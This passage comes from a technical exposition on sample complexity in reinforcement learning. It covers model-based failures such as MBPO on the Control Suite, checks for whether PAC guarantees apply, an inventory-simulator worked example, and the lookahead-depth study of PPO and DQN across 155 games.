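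For Pong, Lu and colleagues added a loss for the pixels that show the ball. If the ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in an image, it makes up about a thousandth of an ordinary pixel loss, although the whole game depends on it. They trained new models on recorded games, with three seeds each, then trained policies on the images these models produced. The extra loss raised the average Pong score by 5.8 to 12 points for four of the five designs. The fifth, STORM, stayed at −21 because its main fault was a poor response to actions.

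Even the best of these averages was −1.0, far from the maximum of 21. Lu and colleagues also chose the weight of the extra loss by comparing the same kind of Pong scores, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. For DreamerV3, a weight ten times higher or lower than the chosen one gave a score of −21, worse than with no extra loss.

### Predicted data that stop an agent from learning

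MBPO's success on Gym made it a standard example of how a model saves data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran it on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine as Gym and has similar robots. MBPO consistently matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks, but on six of the 15 Control Suite tasks it never improved on its random starting policy. SAC learned all six of those tasks, and MBPO differs from SAC only in its use of predicted data. ALM, a model-based method built on a different model-free algorithm, failed in the same way.

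Model error was the first suspected cause of MBPO's failures. The model's predictions were off by well under 25 per cent on Gym, but by more than 25 per cent on the tasks where MBPO failed, and by more than 100 per cent for a one-legged hopping robot. Lowering the share of predicted transitions in MBPO's training batches from the usual 95 per cent improved the results, but on one humanoid task even a small share did serious harm.

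Next, they replaced the model with the simulator itself, so that every predicted transition was correct. MBPO then learned on tasks where it had failed before, but still wasn't more efficient than SAC on four of the six tasks in this test. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but it helped SAC even more. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the problem was fundamental and that current techniques couldn't fix it.

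Within a year, the follow-up *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) identified two causes that were easier to fix. One appeared in a task where a humanoid has to stand up. MBPO's model predicts the next state and the reward together, and the two can have very different scales. In this task, errors in the state dominated the training loss, so the model hardly learned the reward and predicted rewards near zero. Most of the training data came from the model, so the value function learned to assign little value to anything the robot did.

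The second cause was that the model predicted the change in the state instead of the next state. This is standard practice and works well when states change slowly, but on the humanoid task it made the predictions much more uncertain.

The fix is to rescale the state and reward targets separately and to predict the next state directly. Either change alone helped little, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where, by the later paper's count, MBPO had failed completely. Its results on Gym stayed as good as before. Two methods that filter out or penalize uncertain predictions also failed on the humanoid task until they received the same changes, so their uncertainty estimates couldn't make up for a badly trained model.

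The repair didn't work for the hopping robot. Its observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, which the model's normal distributions describe poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. Oddly, a repaired model beat SAC on most tasks when a perfect model had not. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

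All these failures break an assumption that the guarantees for finite tables depend on:

| Symptom | Test | Assumption broken |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are good for one step but drift over many | Feed the model its own predictions and plot the error at each step | The data cover every state-action pair, so the model is accurate wherever a rollout leads |
| The prediction error falls but the return doesn't rise | Run the planner with models saved at different points of training | The model class contains the true environment |
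| The predicted return is far above the real one | Compare the two for the chosen policy, and for others if possible | The model's values are accurate even for a policy chosen with the same data |
| The agent does worse with search than without it | Switch search on and off with the same model, and check the value estimates against real returns | The planner finds a nearly optimal policy in the model |
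| The agent plays well, but a new policy trained in its frozen model fails | Train a policy from scratch in the frozen model and test it in the real environment | The model is accurate for every policy the planner might consider |
| Adding predicted transitions stops learning | Vary their share, compare predicted with recorded rewards, and replace the model with the simulator | The rewards are known or easy to estimate |

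## Checking whether a guarantee applies to a given problem

A user can check most of these assumptions before collecting any data. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that nearly every sample bound is roughly the product of a factor for how poorly the data cover the relevant behaviour, a factor for the complexity of the environment or model class, a power of the horizon, and 1/ε². Steier offers this as a reading aid, not a theorem, but it helps locate the factor that makes a bound useless. The first checks below determine which theorem is relevant, and the last determines whether its bound is small enough to be useful.

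1. Data access: can the learner sample any state and action, only the states it reaches, or only a fixed log? A simulator that always restarts from the same state is not a sampling oracle.
2. States: can someone list them, and are there few enough to sample every state-action pair many times? If not, the problem needs a structured class, such as a linear model with known features.
3. Observability: does the learner see everything that affects the next state and reward?
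4. Realizability: does the model class contain the true environment? A full transition table always does.
5. Planning: can the planner find a nearly optimal policy in the model? Value iteration can for a table, but a neural policy trained on rollouts may not.
6. Coverage: do the data include enough of what the best policy does? With a sampling oracle they do automatically.
7. Budget: is the number of samples above the burn-in, and above what the theorem requires once its constants are included?

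One way to test whether the current observation is a complete state is to give a predictor the previous observation as well. If its predictions on held-out data improve, the current observation is incomplete. Steier notes that when the state is hidden and the problem has no special structure, planning is PSPACE-complete and learning can take exponentially many samples. Both become manageable if the observations reveal which of a small number m of hidden states the agent is in, because the bounds then grow with m. In logged data, a treatment can also look better or worse than it is if the doctor chose it partly on impressions that nobody recorded.

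Steier proposes a test of realizability for linear value functions. The user collects data with a random policy, fits the values by regression, and measures how much the two sides of the Bellman equation differ on held-out data. If the difference grows with the horizon, the features are inadequate. Passing the test is weaker evidence that they are adequate, because a random policy may never reach the states that matter.

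To check coverage, Steier suggests comparing the log with a candidate policy. If the estimated coverage ratio is below 30, the user can go ahead with a pessimistic method. If it is between 30 and 100, the resulting policy needs a separate evaluation, and if it is above 100, it is better not to deploy a new policy. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and they apply to coverage of the candidate policy rather than the best policy, which is unknown.

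### An inventory simulator

A shop stocks one product. The state is the number of units on the shelf, from 0 to 999, and each evening the manager picks one of ten order sizes. Given any stock level and order, a simulator samples the next evening's stock level. With γ = 0.9, values go up to 10, and the manager accepts a loss of ε = 0.5, or 5 per cent of that range.

The simulator is a sampling oracle, the 10,000 state-action pairs are easy to list, and a table can represent any transition probabilities. The learner samples every pair equally often, so the data cover all of them. Planning takes a computer a few seconds, since about 110 sweeps of value iteration bring the policy's value within 0.0025 of the best in the model.

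Whether the state is observable depends on the product. If people buy more at weekends, the stock level alone doesn't determine the probabilities for the next day, so the state must also include the day of the week. That multiplies both the number of states S and the number of samples needed by seven.

The formula 1/((1−γ)³ε²) gives 1,000/0.25 = 4,000 samples per state-action pair, or 4 · 10⁷ in all. This is 400 times the burn-in that Li and colleagues proved, SA/(1−γ) = 10⁵. The 2013 guarantee by Azar and colleagues would not cover this case, because with 1,000 states it holds only for ε up to 0.1. The transition table has only 10⁷ entries, fewer than the number of samples, so this problem is too small to show the theory's most surprising result, that a learner can find a good policy from fewer samples than the table has entries.

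The plug-in guarantee therefore applies, but these figures omit constants and logarithms. Zurek and Chen's theorem, which includes them explicitly, requires 82 million draws per pair at δ = 0.05. At a million transitions a second, that takes nine and a half days, compared with 40 seconds for 4,000 draws per pair. With only 4,000 draws, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 72, which is uninformative because no value exceeds 10. A sensible user would compute one policy from 4,000 draws per pair and another from 16,000, then run both in the simulator. If their values hardly differ, more samples are probably unnecessary, though this wouldn't prove it.

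Even 4,000 draws per pair may be far too many. If demand doesn't depend on the stock level or the order, one observed day of demand shows what would have happened for all 10,000 pairs. The plug-in theorem's sample count doesn't reflect this, because it has to be large enough for every possible transition table.

The guarantee also compares policies in the simulator, not in the shop. If the absolute errors in each row of the simulator's probabilities add up to η, then by the simulation lemma the further loss in the shop is at most γη/(1−γ)² = 90η. To keep this bound below 0.5, η must be below 0.0056.

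### Atari with 100,000 decisions

Atari 100k allows only 100,000 steps per game, which is too few for the guarantees to apply, whatever else is true of the problem. The agent also has to explore, and it sees images. A single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so agents combine several images or use a memory. Nobody knows whether a given network can represent a game exactly, and planning is approximate.

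In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to list the states of Atari games. In some games they found more than 100 million states within ten decisions, or five seconds of play. With at least three actions, such a game has over 300 million state-action pairs. The agent makes 100,000 decisions, so it can try fewer than one in a thousand of them. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, and ε equal to a tenth of the largest value, the worst-case formula gives about 10¹³ transitions, which is 100 million times the number of decisions the agent makes.

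Yet agents learn in two hours of play, and the best reach human level in many of the games. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns only the hardest problems of a given size, where trying one state-action pair reveals nothing about the others. In a video game, moving a paddle left has much the same effect wherever the other objects are, and a good player never sees most of the possible states, so the games are not worst cases. The remaining question is what makes them easier, and whether someone could measure it.

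### Bounds that depend on the problem

One approach is to replace the worst case with properties of the problem at hand. Zanette and colleagues did this in 2019 for a learner with a sampling oracle. Let Δ(s,a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a) be the action gap, the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Let σ²(s,a) be the variance of the reward plus γ² times the variance of V∗ over the next states. As *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports, their algorithm, BESPOKE, needs about

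n(s,a) = min{ 1/((1−γ)³ε²), σ²(s,a)/g² + 1/((1−γ)g) }, with g = max{Δ(s,a), (1−γ)ε},

draws from each pair, up to logarithms. The first expression is the worst-case number, so the bound is never worse than that. The second is small if an action is clearly bad or its outcome hardly varies.

Suppose that, in the shop, every wrong order costs 0.5, rewards are fixed, and next-state values have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each wrong order then needs 0.81 + 20 ≈ 21 draws, and the best order in each state needs 81 + 200 = 281. The total is about 470,000 draws, or about 1/85 of 4 · 10⁷.

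To calculate this number, the manager would have to know Q∗ and V∗, which the learner is trying to find. BESPOKE can run without them because it estimates gaps as it goes and stops sampling actions that look clearly bad. But the manager can't use the formula to predict how long the sampling will take.

Finding the lowest possible number of samples for a particular problem is difficult even in theory. In *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, Al Marjani and Proutiere (2020) showed that the exact lower bound is the solution of a non-convex optimization problem, so it is hard to base an algorithm on it. They used a simpler approximation, again based on gaps and variances.

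Without an oracle, the learner also has to reach each state, so the bounds include the probability of reaching it. PEDEL, the algorithm closest to optimal among those known in 2023, keeps a list of all deterministic policies. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the list has 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries.

Model-based exploration with bonuses avoids that list. In *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that when every wrong action has a clear gap, the regret of MVP eventually grows like a power of log K instead of √K. For each wrong action, the bound contains the variance of the total reward divided by that action's gap. They also proved a matching lower bound for this part, in which even states the agent rarely visits contribute.

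However, the upper bound also contains the term SAH⁴ · max(S,H) · log K. In the same example, this term alone exceeds the total reward available for about the first 19 billion episodes. It remains even in deterministic problems, where the variance is zero. For those problems, the earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues bounded MVP's total regret by about 400,000, so the large term probably comes from the proof and not from the algorithm.

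### Lookahead depth in 155 games

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan measured which bounds match what deep reinforcement learning does in practice. They built tables for 155 deterministic problems: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen video games and 33 on MiniGrid mazes. Their program tried every action in every reachable state, so they could calculate optimal policies and bounds exactly. They then ran two model-free methods for five million steps on each problem. PPO, which improves a policy directly, found an optimal policy in 95 problems. DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, did so in 117.

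The tables unexpectedly showed that in 104 of the 155 problems, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value under a random policy. The repairable machine also has this property. If the operator chooses each action with equal probability, running fast is worth 2.28 and running slowly 2.52, while repairing is worth 0.96 and waiting 0.64. Picking the higher value in each state gives the best policy, although these values are far below the optimal values. PPO succeeded in 80 of the 104 problems with this property, but in only 15 of the other 51.

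This suggested a simple algorithm for deterministic problems:

1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Repeat this m times and average the total reward.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence, move one step forward and start again.

For episodes of H steps, this takes H²Aᵏm transitions. Laidlaw and colleagues define D as the smallest value of k + log_A m for which m is large enough for the algorithm to find an optimal policy at least half the time. With the k and m that give this minimum, the algorithm takes H²A^D transitions. They call D the "effective horizon", but that term is also used for 1/(1−γ), which is unrelated, so "lookahead depth" is a clearer name here.

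If only one sequence of H actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds that sequence, and D is close to H. If every correct action earns a reward, D is only slightly more than 1. D stays that low if the game gives the same rewards all at the end, because the random rollouts still reach them. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, with three actions, D is at most 10.2. The formula then gives about 180 million transitions, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

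The table shows how well each bound ranked the problems that PPO or DQN solved, and the factor by which it typically differed from the actual number of steps.

| Basis of the bound | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical factor, PPO | Typical factor, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every action sequence | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 · 10¹⁰ | 6 · 10¹⁰ |
| Visiting every pair by random play | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 million | 4 million |
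| Looking ahead but ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Trying each pair once, as R-max does | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Lookahead depth | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

For comparison, the correlation between PPO's and DQN's results was 0.77. The bound for R-max came closest in size but ranked the problems poorly, which is unsurprising because R-max is designed to try untried actions, while PPO and DQN explore at random.

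Lookahead depth was less impressive at predicting whether a method would succeed at all. Its predictions were right 86 per cent of the time for both PPO and DQN, using a cut-off chosen on the same problems. For DQN, always predicting success would have been right 75 per cent of the time, and the bound based on visiting every pair was right 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers added intermediate rewards to the mazes, lookahead depth predicted the change in PPO's speed better than the bound that ignores later rewards, with a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20. For DQN, it was the worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.35 against 0.70.

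The problems were also simpler than the usual benchmarks. Episodes had 10 to 200 steps, most Atari agents chose two actions a second instead of the usual fifteen, and versions with more than 100 million states were left out. Calculating D exactly requires the full table, which is already enough to plan without learning, so people can use D to explain results afterwards but not to decide in advance how many samples to collect.

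These games were deterministic, so a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness by making each of the 155 problems repeat the previous action with probability 25 per cent. An agent can then no longer return to the same state at will, so the paper's new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to estimate the values of random play and then applies a few steps of value iteration. More than half of the problems still needed no value iteration to reach 95 per cent of the best return.

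PPO solved 96 of these problems, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original lookahead algorithm 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Its sample counts correlated more strongly with PPO's (0.83) and DQN's (0.56) than those two did with each other (0.48). These figures compare algorithms and don't test the formula for D. SQIRL also had an advantage because the researchers searched for its best settings on every problem.

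Later papers have proved the random-policy property for particular kinds of problem. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) covers grid worlds with a single goal, and *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) covers language models that write a solution token by token and earn a reward only if it is correct. The second proof uses the fact that an action has a positive value under random play exactly when some correct solution is still reachable. But the same argument applies to a combination lock with one correct sequence, which is as hard as a problem can be. The property helps only if the differences in value are large enough to detect, which is why D includes the number of rollouts.

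Both studies by Laidlaw and colleagues tested model-free methods. They make it plausible that the games are easy for model-based agents too, but they don't show how many samples a learned model saves.

Theorists can reply that tabular bounds were never meant to predict Atari scores. Chen and colleagues call understanding the limits for finite tables "an indispensable first step" towards efficient learning in larger problems, and note that even these limits were unsettled until recently. Some of the tools already apply beyond finite tables. Cui and Yang, for example, adapted the leave-one-out argument to linear models with infinitely many states. Nothing comparable exists for deep networks, so for now this reply is more useful as a reason to continue the research than as guidance for choosing an agent.

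### What counts as a sample

Sample complexity is measured in transitions, and an experiment's reported total can omit many of them. Kim trained world models on 100,000 transitions per game, but the expert that supplied them had learned from hundreds of millions. The expert's transitions count if the claim is about how quickly an agent can learn a new game for which no expert exists, but not if it is about how much recorded data a model needs.

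Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of samples an agent needs. Suppose a game gives a reward only after 20 correct actions in a row, with four actions to choose from each time. A random policy succeeds about once in a trillion episodes, while a pretrained policy that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 87. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested pretrained policies on 82 of their problems, using policies that imitated human play in Atari games or had learned on other Procgen levels. They report that lookahead depth predicted the effect of pretraining well once the rollouts used the pretrained policy instead of a random one. The same problem can therefore be harder for one agent than for another with the same budget but different pretraining.

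Video is harder to count because it usually doesn't record actions. Suppose a film shows a machine breaking down in a quarter of all steps, and the operator ran it fast half the time. The machine might break down in half of the fast steps and none of the slow ones, or in a quarter of each. These cases can't be told apart from the film, however long it is. A network can still learn from the film what a broken machine looks like, which may reduce the number of labelled transitions the agent needs later.

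The theory counts simulator steps as samples, but they can take far less time than real ones. The shop's 4 · 10⁷ simulated days take seconds or hours, while the same number of real days would take 110,000 years. But someone had to build the simulator from real sales. If demand has 20 possible values, getting η below 0.0056 would take roughly 650,000 days of records, or about 1,800 years. That requirement is very pessimistic because, as before, planning needs accurate averages rather than accurate rows. If next-state values have a standard deviation of 1, three years of records would give the value of any fixed policy a standard error of about 0.3. That is still more than half of the permitted loss, and running more simulator steps doesn't reduce it.

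Tuning also uses samples. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan ran PPO and DQN with two settings each and reported the better one. This is reasonable for measuring how hard a problem is, but a user who doesn't know the better setting needs samples for both runs. A useful report would list real transitions, simulator steps, pretraining data and tuning runs separately, so that readers can add up whichever ones are hard for them to get.

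### When computation costs more than data

When a fast simulator supplies the data, computation can be scarcer than data. An agent can often trade one for the other by changing its number of updates per transition. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that, for a given target score, more updates per transition reduce the data an agent needs, and that the computation needed follows a predictable curve. A user can then choose the most updates per transition that the available computation allows, or the fewest that the available data allows.

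If going from one update per transition to four halves the data an agent needs, from a million transitions to 500,000, the number of updates rises from one million to two million. The change saves 500,000 transitions but adds a million updates, so it is worthwhile only if collecting a transition takes more resources than computing two updates. For a physical robot it nearly always does, but for a fast simulator it may not.

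Larger networks are another way to use more computation. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) studies how to divide a compute budget between network size and updates. Extra updates must run one after another, so they lengthen training but need little additional memory. Both studies cover value-based agents. A model-based agent also needs computation to train its model and generate rollouts, so a comparison at equal numbers of transitions can favour it even when it uses more computation overall.
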